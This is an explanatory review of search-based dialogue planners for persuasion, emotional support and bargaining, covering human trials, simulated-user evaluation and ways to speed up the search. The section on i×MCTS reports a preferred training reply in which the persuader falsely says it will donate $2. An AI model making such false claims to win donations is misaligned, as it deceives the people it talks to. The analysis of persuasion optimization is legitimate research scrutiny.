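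However, the ChatGPT column is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same 20-round search with the same settings won 88.86% against the human replies and plain ChatGPT won 88.84%. In the ablations, the gap is four points. The only difference Yu and colleagues mention is that they cut each ChatGPT reply to its first three sentences in the ablations because the replies were long. If the benefit of search depends on how much of the reply the judge reads, a three-point gap between two kinds of search is weak evidence about which is better.

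### The trial with crowdworkers

Judging single replies can't show whether a plan works, because a plan takes several turns. For the second test, Yu and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid $15 an hour and told participants they would be talking to a chatbot.

ChatGPT wrote the messages for all three chatbots. The first was GDP-Zero with ten rounds and a starting value of 0.25. The second did no search and used the act that ChatGPT rated most likely. The third was RAP, the strongest earlier system for this task, which chose its acts by fixed rules based on expert knowledge.

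Of 216 respondents, 74 did not reach or complete the survey. Yu and colleagues excluded another 31 who couldn't name the charity or had written fewer than three different sentences. That left 40 surveys for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT and 36 for RAP, or about half of the original group. They don't report how many people dropped out or were excluded for each chatbot. This could matter because GDP-Zero needed about 35 seconds of search per reply. If impatient users left, those who stayed may have been easier to please.

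The most important question was how likely people were to donate. The average stated probability was 0.79 with GDP-Zero, 0.73 with ChatGPT and 0.72 with RAP. Answers varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.37 for GDP-Zero and 0.38 for ChatGPT. The standard error of the difference between these two is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37^2}{40} + \frac{0.38^2}{35}} \approx 0.09$$

The lead of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.23. A trial would need roughly 600 people per chatbot to reliably detect a true difference of 0.06.

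A stated probability of donating is also weaker evidence than a donation, because people can tell a chatbot's makers that they would probably donate and then give nothing. The original PersuasionForGood study, by contrast, measured donations that came out of the participants' own pay.

The ratings favored GDP-Zero more clearly. The last column shows GDP-Zero's advantage over ChatGPT divided by the standard error, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations assuming different people rated each chatbot. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

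| Rating, from 1 to 5 | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero | Advantage over ChatGPT, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased intention to donate | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 | 2.8 |
| Strong arguments | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 | 1.8 |
| Convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 | 1.8 |
| Diverse strategies | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.95 | 0.6 |
| Manipulative (lower is better) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.1 |
| Natural | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 2.4 |
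| Relevant | 4.64 | 4.31 | 4.59 | 1.7 |
| Coherent | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.42 | 2.1 |

Yu and colleagues report that GDP-Zero rated significantly better on six measures, apparently compared with ChatGPT: intention to donate, strong arguments, convincing, manipulative, natural and coherent. By the table's calculation, four of the six pass the threshold, while "strong arguments" and "convincing" fall just short. With eight ratings and the donation question, one difference could also pass by chance.

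None of GDP-Zero's advantages over RAP reaches two standard errors. This comparison matters because RAP also follows a plan but doesn't simulate conversations. The trial is some evidence that people prefer a chatbot with a plan, but it doesn't establish that searching through simulated conversations produces a better plan than rules written in advance.

Timing could explain why GDP-Zero got a lower "manipulative" score even though it optimizes persuasion. It asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in turns six to ten. A chatbot that waits before asking for money probably feels less pushy. In turns three to five, GDP-Zero also divided its messages fairly evenly among logical, emotional and credibility appeals, while ChatGPT relied heavily on logical ones. But the score only measures whether people felt manipulated, and people often don't notice successful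 manipulation.

### Later trials with people

Live trials remain few, and most of the later ones tested systems that don't search during the conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to GDP-Zero's trial. It used MCTS with a simulated user to find better and worse replies to the same message, then trained a language model to favor the better ones. The trained model replies without searching. In simulated persuasion, this training raised the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29, but the study didn't test the persuader on people.

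They did test an emotional support model they had trained the same way. Three research assistants discussed the same problems with this model and with the version from before the search-based training, without knowing which was which. They rated the new model 8.1 for supportiveness on a ten-point scale, and the old one 6.9.

Five other people could then use the system for a week whenever something troubled them. This produced 19 usable conversations, ten of them with the new model. Its lead in supportiveness shrank to 7.4 against 7.0, and willingness to use it again was 7.6 against 7.0. With so few conversations, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Still, the study has an advantage over larger ones because the participants talked about their own troubles rather than playing a role.

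Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tested simulation-based training for persuasion with real people. They used a language model to go through finished conversations and suggest better messages to replace ones that had failed. A second model simulated the rest of each conversation after the change, and the system was trained on both the original and the rewritten versions. They report that it greatly outperformed existing dialogue agents in a user study on charity donations and mental health support. This supports learning from simulated conversations, but it doesn't test search, because the system doesn't compare ways the conversation could continue before it replies.

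In a July 2026 trial, people played residents who must decide whether to flee a wildfire. For *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on recorded evacuation conversations. The planner estimates which of several persuasion styles is most likely to end in agreement, and a language model writes the next message in that style. Each participant chose a character, such as a man who didn't want to interrupt his work, and talked to three systems in random order.

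Adding up the results for all the characters, DiPS convinced 44 out of 54 residents. A language model with no planner and no examples convinced 42, and a version that looked up examples from earlier conversations convinced 35. The planner therefore beats the plain model by two conversations, which is well within chance. (In the first round of simulations, DiPS had come last.)

Success also varied with how participants behaved. All three systems succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations when participants kept to the expected script, but in only 47% to 60% when participants made new demands or behaved unexpectedly. In some cases the system wrote plausible messages but never arranged the help that the resident needed, such as a vehicle. A better persuasion style does little for residents who need practical help, such as a driver stranded with elderly passengers.

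Role-play is a weaker test of persuasion than it seems, because agreeing to leave an imaginary house has no real consequences and a participant may give in simply to finish the task. Yu and colleagues avoided negotiation and emotional support for this reason. Participants would have had to invent preferences or problems and might not have answered sincerely, whereas they can respond as themselves when the topic is a charity.

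The largest recent trial with simulation-trained systems tests an assumption that GDP-Zero depends on, although it does not study persuasion. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained writing assistants in conversation with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare two assistants side by side for at least five turns each.

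One assistant had practiced with a language model that was simply told to play a user, which is also how GDP-Zero simulates its users. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no measurable improvement, even though its scores from the training judges had risen greatly. Another assistant had practiced with a simulator that Suh and colleagues had trained on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.8%. Practice with simulated users can therefore help an assistant with real ones.

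Trials of planners are rare partly because participants are hard to recruit. *METRO* (2026) tested a system that learns strategies from transcripts of expert conversations by having five volunteers hold twelve conversations with each method. All five came from the research group or were academic colleagues. Because the same five people took part in all 60 conversations, their reactions were not independent, and colleagues may recognize what the system is trying to do. Larger trials are possible. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations in a competition between prompted negotiation agents, which had no separate planner.

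### Reading a conversation is a different test

Many papers on planners report a "human evaluation" in which annotators read conversations between the planner and a simulated user and choose the better one. No person talks to the system. The ratings of DPDP and NRPA-GD, two later planners that use search, come from evaluations like this.

In *UP-NRPA* (2026), three annotators with backgrounds in language processing and computer science each reviewed 50 dialogue scenarios. One question was "Which assistant is more skilled at comforting you?" But the annotators had no problem of their own that called for comfort, so they could only guess how the assistant's messages would feel to someone who did.

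People who read the transcripts can notice incoherent, repetitive or unkind messages, and they can compare two systems on the same case. They can't observe how a person would have answered, because the replies come from a simulated user. If that simulated user is easily persuaded, the system will look skilled to them.

Judging a single reply is harder still, because its effects may come several turns later. Wang, Song and colleagues had two annotators compare 160 pairs of replies for each task. When the annotators disagreed with the search about which reply was better, they had mostly called the pair a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have been unable to foresee how the conversation would develop. The search may also have found a difference that matters only to the simulated user.

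*MA²P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a persuasion system that first infers the other person's beliefs and wishes. The evidence for it comes far more from simulation than from live conversation. In 525 simulated test cases, the system raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 45% to 79%. Two master's students compared transcripts from 400 cases. The only live evidence comes from one undergraduate, who held ten conversations without knowing which system was replying. The student found the basic model more tiring because it took more effort to get their concerns across. Zhang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a user study.

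Readers' opinions can also differ from the outcome in the simulation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, trained a planner against a simulated user and had five graduate students compare its conversations with those of three systems based on GPT-5.5, a much larger model. In the charity task, the students found the trained planner more persuasive than all three. Yet it obtained a commitment to donate in 46% of its simulated conversations, compared with 44% or 45% for the others, a difference of one or two simulated donors in 100 test cases.

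The same experiment suggests that the gains from 2023 may not carry over to newer models. GPT-5.5 without planning obtained a commitment in 45% of conversations, and none of the six planning methods that Ma and colleagues added to it did better. None of the six was a tree search, so search might still help, but it would have to improve on a model that is much better at persuasion than gpt-3.5-turbo was. No real people took part in the experiment's conversations.

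## How can the search be made fast enough for live conversation?

GDP-Zero's ten-round search sends up to 74 requests to a language model and takes about 36 seconds per message, which is longer than most people will wait. Searches that look further ahead are even slower. Chen and colleagues timed one in which Llama-3-8B, a small language model, wrote both sides of each simulated conversation to a depth of six turns. One round took 16.6 seconds on average, so a chatbot with three seconds to plan would usually not finish a single round.

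Researchers have tried to speed up the search by running it only on difficult turns, simulating without generating text, considering fewer moves, and completing the search before the conversation starts. These methods all lose some of the benefits of a full search.

### Searching only when the planner is unsure

*Planning Like Human* (He et al.) describes DPDP (Dual-Process Dialogue Planning), which combines a fast planner with a slow one. It is based on dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people handle familiar situations by intuition and unfamiliar ones by deliberation. The fast planner is a small trained network that assigns each dialogue act a probability based on the conversation. The slow planner is MCTS, running on GDP-Zero's code.

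A gate decides which of them picks the next act. It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest:

$$\delta = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

If the network gives "question" 0.70 and "reflection of feelings" 0.10, the gap $\delta$ is 0.60 and the system asks a question without searching. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the planner searches. A developer chooses roughly what share of turns should get a search, say 25%, and the planner searches whenever $\delta$ is in the lowest 25% of values recorded so far, so the threshold changes during use. This makes the amount of searching predictable, but the planner will search on the quarter of turns with the smallest gaps even if $\delta$ was fairly large on all of them.

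A small gap doesn't always mean a difficult choice. Someone who has just lost a job might welcome a question and some comfort equally, and the search then takes time to choose between two good acts. The gate also doesn't catch cases where the network is confident but wrong.

He and colleagues train the network in two stages. The first uses annotated human conversations, which contain poor moves as well as good ones. So that the network doesn't simply copy both, ChatGPT scores the conversation after every turn, and the training minimizes

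$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the network's probability for the act the human supporter chose at turn $t$, and $\hat{Q}$ is the sum of the scores, with later ones slightly discounted. A positive sum raises the act's probability, and a negative sum lowers it.

In the second stage, MCTS picks every act in conversations with a simulated user. The network learns from these acts and their scores, and it also supplies the prior for the search. As the network improves, the search improves too and gives it better examples. AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, learned in a similar loop. This stage of training took 5 hours for ESConv and 15.5 hours for CraigslistBargain. On ESConv, either stage alone gave a success rate of about 87%, and the two together gave 90%. PPDPP, the earlier planner that also works without search, reached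 85%.

When He and colleagues ran the search on every turn, the success rate on ESConv rose from 90% to 99%, or from 117 to 129 of the 130 test cases. These conversations averaged barely two turns, which He and colleagues call unrealistic.

On CIMA, the Italian exercises, searching on half the turns did best, at 98.2%, while searching on every turn gave 97.3%. He et al. call this "overthinking" and suggest that long simulations lead to mistakes in simple tasks, but the difference is only one conversation out of 113 test cases.

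The drawback is larger on CraigslistBargain. The last column of the table is the average sale-to-list ratio divided by the success rate. Because a failed negotiation counts as 0, this gives the average ratio for the deals the buyer closed.

| Turns with search | SR | AT | SL, all negotiations | SL, closed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.5% | 5.03 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 22% | 83.0% | 3.69 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
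| 51% | 94.7% | 2.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 96.8% | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 97.3% | 2.78 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With search, the buyer almost always gets a deal, but the discount is only half as large as with the trained network alone. For the $275 television in the earlier example, the network's ratio of 0.55 means about $46 off, and the search's 0.28 means about $23 off. He and colleagues suggest that the search gets less because it ends a negotiation as soon as the deal passes a preset threshold, instead of continuing for a better price. The network learned mostly from the more profitable of the searched negotiations. A buyer who can easily find another television would do better with the network alone, even if the search were instant.

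How much the search needs the trained network also depends on the task. He and colleagues ran it on every turn with different priors.

| Planner | SR on ESConv | SR on CIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Search, prior from the trained network | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Search, equal prior for every act | 98.5% | 77.0% |
| Search, prior from ChatGPT, as in GDP-Zero | 97.7% | 75.2% |
| Trained network, no search | 90.0% | 94.7% |

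In emotional support, several acts may suit a given moment, so the search can start from almost any prior. In the translation exercises, there is often only one suitable act, such as a hint when the student asks a question, and the search often fails to find it in ten rounds of simulation. ChatGPT's first guesses were no better than treating all the acts as equally likely. On this task, GDP-Zero's combination of ChatGPT and search scores almost 20 points lower than a small network that doesn't search.

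Three annotators also compared DPDP's network, without search, with PPDPP on 50 ESConv conversations. They preferred DPDP's network overall. It gave more advice, while PPDPP expressed more empathy, and the two were about equally good at identifying the problem. He et al. attribute the preference to the extra advice. The annotators did not rate any conversation in which DPDP searched, so the rise from 90% to 99% is based on ChatGPT's judgment.

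According to He and colleagues, a simulated turn without search needs three language model requests: one for the system's message, one for the simulated user's reply and one for the evaluator. (With a real user, only the first is necessary.) Choosing an act by search can take 30 requests. The gate reduces the average wait but not the longest. If the planner searches on half the turns, the user gets quick replies on the other half but waits as long as before when the planner is least sure what to do.

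### Simulating without writing text

A search spends most of its time generating messages that are never sent to the user. SCOPE, the planner that Chen and colleagues built, avoids generating them by working with embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The numbers work like coordinates, so conversations with similar content lie close together. SCOPE takes its embeddings from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta released for detecting harmful content, and each one describes a conversation with 4,096 numbers. Each new message moves the conversation to a different point. SCOPE learns how conversations tend to move between points, then searches over those movements.

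At each turn a language model writes five candidate replies. If $f$ is the embedding model and $s$ the conversation so far, SCOPE represents a reply $a$ by the movement it causes:

$$\tilde{a} = f(s + a) - f(s)$$

SCOPE then uses a transition model with two parts. One predicts where the user's answer will take the conversation, and the other predicts how the chatbot's next message will move it. By alternating between them, SCOPE can simulate several turns without generating any text.

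People react differently to the same message, so the transition model has to produce varied predictions. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average outcome. If half the users warm to a message and half take offense, it predicts a lukewarm reaction that nobody has. Chen and colleagues therefore trained four networks for each part on different portions of the data. This only partly solves the problem, because each network still tends towards the average. They found that the four together predicted the direction of movement well but made the steps too short. Human messages were harder to predict than the chatbot's.

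A reward model, $F$, estimates the score of a whole conversation from its position. The reward for one turn is the change in that score:

$$\tilde{R}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a},\tilde{s}') \approx F(\tilde{s}') - F(\tilde{s})$$

MCTS then runs as usual, and SCOPE sends the candidate with the highest average result. Chen and colleagues trained the transition model on a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, which is an advantage over GDP-Zero's prompted simulated user. Training took six to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, and they reused the trained model for all their tests.

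Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on two goals. One was to get the user to write more, as a stand-in for engagement, and the other was to keep the conversation free of harmful content. Neither involves persuading the user of anything. One example shows how lookahead can help avoid harmful content. Asked whether it believes in love at first sight, a chatbot could reply that people can feel an intense connection immediately, or that it is better to get to know someone first. Llama Guard 2 classifies neither reply as harmful, but SCOPE gave the first a lower value, −0.30 against about −0.12. Chen and colleagues explain that talk of intense connections is more likely to lead to sexual content later.

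SCOPE planned for three seconds per turn in one set of tests, with opening messages from a collection unlike the training data. Over five turns, users wrote on average 148 more tokens (words or parts of words) than when the system picked a candidate at random. With a planner that used a language model to look one turn ahead, they wrote only 37 more tokens than with random picks.

Chen and colleagues also compared SCOPE with ordinary MCTS, in which a language model wrote the simulated messages. SCOPE scored higher with one second of planning than ordinary MCTS did with about 70 seconds. Ordinary MCTS takes 16.6 seconds per round, so it completes about four rounds in 70 seconds, which is too few to try all five candidates even once. SCOPE takes 0.18 seconds per round and completes five or six in one second. It therefore did better by evaluating every candidate roughly than ordinary MCTS did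 by evaluating only some of them in detail. Ordinary MCTS might still do better than SCOPE if it had enough time to try each candidate repeatedly, but that would take too long for live conversation.

No real people took part in these tests. Mistral-Nemo simulated the users, while ordinary MCTS used a different language model for its simulations. This makes the test somewhat harder than the usual kind, in which the same simulated user is used for both planning and testing. However, the two simulated users had identical instructions.

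Chen and colleagues prove that searching in the embedding space picks the same reply as searching over text, but only if every conversation has its own point in the space and both learned models are exact. Neither condition holds in practice. One version of the transition model predicted positions well, but the harmfulness scores at those positions were often wrong until Chen and colleagues trained the model to get both right. Small errors in position can evidently change the score a lot.

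SCOPE also works best when the score changes a little on every turn, as message length does. Chen and colleagues warn that tasks with a single moment of success, such as solving a Rubik's cube, give the planner too little to learn from. Persuading a user to donate is closer to that kind of task, since the user may give no sign of agreeing until the end. SCOPE's speed is promising, but it has no results on PersuasionForGood or the other three standard collections, so its success rate on them is unknown.

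Developers also can't read SCOPE's simulations, because its tree contains lists of 4,096 numbers. GDP-Zero's tree contains messages, which can show a developer that the planner predicts a false promise will work.

### Considering fewer moves

In some conversations, most moves can be ruled out without simulation. For example, a bank's agent who calls a customer to activate a credit card must verify the customer's identity before setting a password. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to limit the search. The rules are set out in a standard operating procedure (SOP), a flowchart of the agent's actions and the customer's possible responses.

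Before the conversation, a language model draws the flowchart from a description of the task. During the conversation, a language model proposes moves for the search from the current position in the flowchart and the two levels below it. The planner can still make other moves. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, it tries again to persuade a customer who hesitates over an invitation to an event, although the flowchart doesn't list persuasion at that point.

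Even with these limits, the search is too slow for a phone call. Llama3-70B took 2.6 seconds and cost 5.5 cents per turn when it followed the flowchart without searching. With MCTS, it took 19.5 seconds and cost 46 cents. Conversations in Li and colleagues' collection average just under eight turns, so a conversation of that length would cost about $3.50 with MCTS instead of 42 cents. The share of conversations that reached their goal rose from 22% to 41% with MCTS.

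Li and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a simpler search method, with the same flowchart. It took 28 seconds per turn and succeeded 39% of the time. MCTS was faster, but its success rate was only two percentage points higher. They don't report how long MCTS takes without the flowchart, so it is unclear how much time the narrower tree saves. They list running time among the method's limitations.

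The way the search scores a move is unusual. Li and colleagues define the value as

$$Q = \lambda\,\bigl(L + (1-\lambda)\,T\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the language model's judgment of whether the move makes sense at that point, and $T$ rewards finishing the task. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the $T$ term disappear. As published, then, the search looks for a sensible sequence of steps and gives no direct weight to success. This may work well when the procedure itself leads to the goal. It would be a poor way to plan a charity appeal, where a conversation can make perfect sense and end without a donation.

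The flowchart also has to be accurate. Li and colleagues tested the planner with flowcharts of varying quality and found that small improvements to poor ones made no difference, but better ones led to clearly better conversations. GPT-4o drew flowcharts whose paths matched the human-checked ones with an F1 score of 72 out of 100, and a smaller model they trained for the purpose reached 77. A company that already has a written procedure can use that instead of a generated flowchart.

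In a direct comparison using GPT-4o, Li and colleagues' planner chose the same next action as the reference conversation 86% of the time, compared with 72% for DPDP. This is weak evidence about DPDP as He and colleagues designed it, because Li and colleagues adapted it to work without training, and its result on the translation task depended on its trained network.

### Searching before the conversation

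The search doesn't have to be fast if it runs before the conversation. Wang and colleagues used such a search, which they call i×MCTS, to produce pairs of better and worse replies. They then used those pairs to train the emotional support model tested in the week-long trial described earlier.

Each node of this tree is a complete message, and the tree is far too large to search during a live conversation. Each expansion adds three messages, every level can hold up to 81, and a simulated conversation can go 15 levels deep in persuasion and 25 in emotional support. To limit the tree's growth, the persuasion version keeps the branches in which the simulated user's messages sound most positive. This saves time, but it may discard branches in which the persuader first draws out an objection and then answers it.

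Each candidate message also gets only one simulated reply, to keep the tree simple. This brings back a problem that GDP-Zero's open-loop search tries to reduce, where one odd reply can distort a message's estimated value. Wang and colleagues partly compensate by exploring many conversations from the same message.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to teach a model from pairs of answers. For a conversation $C$ with a preferred reply $a^+$ and a rejected reply $a^-$, it minimizes

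$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid C)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^+\mid C)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid C)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^-\mid C)}\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives the probability of a reply under the original model and $\pi_\theta$ its probability under the new one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls when the new model becomes more likely than the old one to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one.

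In one pair, the simulated user thanks the persuader for information about Save the Children. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" In the preferred reply, the persuader says it plans to donate $2 and asks the user to do the same. This moves the conversation towards a donation, but the claim is false because a language model has no money to donate. Training on such pairs teaches the model to make such false claims, and a developer who sees only the finished model may not learn where they came from.

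Training raised the share of simulated emotional support conversations in which the user voiced all their negative thoughts and feelings from 64% to 80%, across 128 conversations. Wang and colleagues compared this with a light form of live selection, in which the original model writes three replies and a scoring model trained on the same pairs picks the best. Live selection reached only 66%. In persuasion, the average simulated donation was $0.73 with live selection and $1.29 after training.

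Lu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MCTSr-Zero*, also use search to make training data, but their search doesn't simulate the user's reaction. It looks for a better version of a single counseling reply. In each round it either revises an existing version or starts again with new instructions, based on criticism of an earlier attempt. The language model scores every version from 0 to 10 against 16 standards for good counseling, several times over, and the value of a version is

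$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{lowest score} + \text{average score})$$

Scores of 8, 8 and 5 average 7 but give a value of 6, so a reply that consistently looks decent ranks above one that sometimes looks bad. Lu and colleagues chose this approach because counseling has no clear moment of success for a search to aim for. But it means the search can't identify questions that seem unremarkable now but will help the client open up three turns later.

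Lu and colleagues then trained a model, PsyLLM, on conversations built this way. *MCTSr-Zero* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that PsyLLM scored 90.9 out of 100 on PsyEval, a test of simulated counseling, compared with 88.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.7 for GPT-4.1. All three models date from early 2025. Lu and colleagues also designed PsyEval, including the 16 criteria that its AI judge applies. The result shows that a model can learn to meet standards that a search has applied, but an independent test with different criteria would be better evidence of good counseling.

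DPDP allows a rough estimate of how much of the benefit of search a model keeps when it learns from searches instead of running them. After the first stage of training, its network alone succeeded in 113 of the 130 ESConv cases, and search with that network as the prior succeeded in 127. After further training on conversations planned with search, the network alone succeeded in 117, so it gained 4 of the 14 extra successes that search had provided. On CIMA, it gained all 6.

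*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from a related problem, choosing which of several language models should reply at each turn. Its system, DialRouter, first uses MCTS to explore the consequences of these choices with a simulated user, then trains a small network to imitate the search. The network takes 0.03 seconds per decision. Each score in the table is the average share of a checklist of user needs that the conversation met, and the last column shows how much of the search's advantage over the best single model the network kept.

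| Models to choose from | Best single model | Trained network | Live search | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 77.6% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 47% |
| Three Llama models | 72.6% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.1 | 85.1% | 89.9% | 96.1% | 44% |
| Three Qwen models, new topics | 81.7% | 83.7% | 91.5% | 20% |
| Three Llama models, new topics | 80.2% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 29% |

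The network kept a little under half of the advantage on familiar topics, but less than a third on legal and financial questions, which Zhang and colleagues had left out of the training data. This is expected, since a live search can simulate a situation it has never met, while a trained network relies on the situation's resemblance to earlier ones. The test with new topics had only 66 conversations. The live search also has an unfair advantage in all five rows because it plans with the same simulated user and scoring model as the test. With real users, the network could keep a larger or smaller share.

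DialRouter uses a lookup that takes about 0.01 seconds in place of live simulation. At each turn, it finds the most similar situation from the earlier searches and gives the network what happened next as a hint about how the conversation may continue. Without the lookup, the average score for the Qwen models drops from 83.3% to 80.0%.

### What each shortcut gives up

The running costs below come from different computers, models and tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

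| Method | Extra cost of a live turn | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, ten rounds | 36 s | The user's time |
| DPDP | Up to 30 requests when it searches | Lookahead on turns where the network is confident |
| SCOPE | 1–3 s | Simulations that a developer can read |
| ChatSOP | 17 s and 40 cents | Most moves outside the procedure |
| i×MCTS | None | Simulation of this particular conversation |
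| MCTSr-Zero | None | Any simulation of the user's reaction |
| DialRouter | 0.03 s | Half or more of the advantage of live search |

Only SCOPE and the methods that search in advance are clearly fast enough for live chat. DPDP's network is fast enough on its own, but when the gate triggers a full search, the user has to wait for it to finish. None of these delays would matter over email, where the better choice would depend on cost and success.

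Searching in advance moves the computation to training instead of eliminating it. DPDP ran 500 practice conversations for ESConv, with a search on every turn. A service that searched live would do the same amount of work for every 500 conversations with users. Searching in advance therefore saves a lot of computation for a busy chatbot, but almost none for one that handles a few hundred conversations before its developers change the task.

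Training in advance also builds the planner's errors into the model until someone retrains it. If the simulated user is too easy to please, a live search will make the same mistake in each conversation, but a developer can correct this in an afternoon by replacing the simulated user. A model already trained on thousands of overly generous replies would have to be retrained as well.

### Do newer models still gain from search?

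Speeding up the search makes sense only if the search still improves current models' replies. Li and colleagues ran the same test with an older and a newer model, measuring how often the system chose the right next action.

| Model | No flowchart or search | Flowchart only | Flowchart and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6% | 63.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

The flowchart helped both models by a similar amount, 15 and 12 points. Search added another 13 points for GPT-3.5 but only 4 for GPT-4o, which already made many of the choices that GPT-3.5 needed search to find. The pattern isn't uniform across models, though. With search, the share of conversations in which every action was right rose from 12% to 32% for Llama3-70B but fell from 31% to 29% for Qwen1.5-72B.

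DialRouter's results with newer models are more favorable to search. Live search that chose between Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 96.1%, 11 points above the best single model. A version that looked only one turn ahead reached 91.8%, so over half of the 11-point gain doesn't require long-range planning. The search was also choosing between models, which may bring more variety than choosing between dialogue acts for one model.

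Zhang and colleagues also ran all of these models with reasoning switched off. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these can include predictions of how the user might react. This is an informal kind of lookahead, without repeated trials or averages, and it also takes time. A fair test would give a reasoning model and a tree search the same number of seconds per reply.

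## Why do recent planners report success rates near 100%?

In 2023, ChatGPT without a planner reached its goal in 77% of the ESConv tests and closed a deal in 38% of the CraigslistBargain tests. Several later planners score between 97% and 100% on both. Better models and longer searches explain some of the rise. But the tests are also easy to pass, because a planner can try out its moves on the same simulated user that is used in the test, and because each conversation ends as soon as it looks like a success.

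### Rehearsing whole conversations

The perfect scores come from two planners built by the same group. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NRPA-GD, and *UP-NRPA* adds descriptions of individual users to it. Both replace MCTS with nested rollout policy adaptation, a search method previously used for routing problems and single-player games.

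This method doesn't grow a tree. It gives each dialogue act $a$ a weight $\pi(a)$ and picks acts at random, with the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\pi(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\pi(a')}}$$

The language model plays both sides until the simulated user reaches the goal or the turns run out. A success scores 1, minus 0.001 for each turn, so a success after three turns is worth 0.997. The search remembers the best conversation so far. After each new simulation, it goes through the acts in that best conversation and, for each one, lowers all the weights a little and raises the weight of the act itself:

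$$\pi(a') \leftarrow \pi(a') - \alpha P(a') \ \text{ for every act } a', \qquad \text{then} \quad \pi(a) \leftarrow \pi(a) + \alpha$$

Suppose three acts (question, suggestion and reflection of feelings) each have a weight of 0, and so a probability of 1/3, and the step size $\alpha$ is 1. If the best conversation consists of a single question, all three weights fall by 0.33 and the question's weight gains 1, which leaves weights of 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The probability of a question rises from 33% to 58%. If the next simulation finds nothing better, the search repeats the update with the same conversation, and the probability rises to 72%.

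The search is nested, meaning that one search can run inside another. Level 1 simulates up to ten conversations. At level 2, each of ten rounds runs a complete level-1 search and then shifts level 2's weights towards the best conversation found. This makes up to 100 conversations in total. (Wang and colleagues give ten rounds in one place and five in another, which would lower the maximum to 25 conversations.) A level can stop early if it no longer finds improvements. After the first success, only a shorter success counts as an improvement.

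MCTS averages the results of an act, while this method keeps the best conversation. Suppose an approach works on one simulated user in ten. MCTS would give it an average near 0.1 and try something else. Ten conversations with this approach would include at least one success 65% of the time, and a hundred almost always would. This method would then shift its weights towards that lucky success. Keeping the best result makes sense for a routing problem, where the same route has the same length every time, but a person may not give the same answer twice, and the system has only one conversation with them.

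NRPA-GD also has just one weight per act for the whole conversation, so the weights can't favor questions early and suggestions late, only one over the other throughout. The order of acts is preserved only in the stored conversation.

### Perfect scores and what they cover

A planner can score almost as well without this kind of search. In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes four acts per turn and a small trained network chooses among them, with no tree search during the conversation. The table compares DialogXpert with the two nested planners.

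| Planner | Language model | SR, bargaining | SL | AT, bargaining | SR, ESConv | AT, ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogXpert | Qwen2.5-14B | 97.5% | 0.44 | 2.3 | 98.8% | 2.3 |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 0.64 | 3.1 | 100% | 3.9 |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 0.52 | 2.6 | 100% | 3.7 |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0.64 | 2.7 | 100% | 4.2 |
| UP-NRPA, level 2 | GPT-4o-mini | 97.9% | 0.91 | 4.7 | 100% | 3.3 |
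| UP-NRPA, level 2 | Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 100% | 2.8 |

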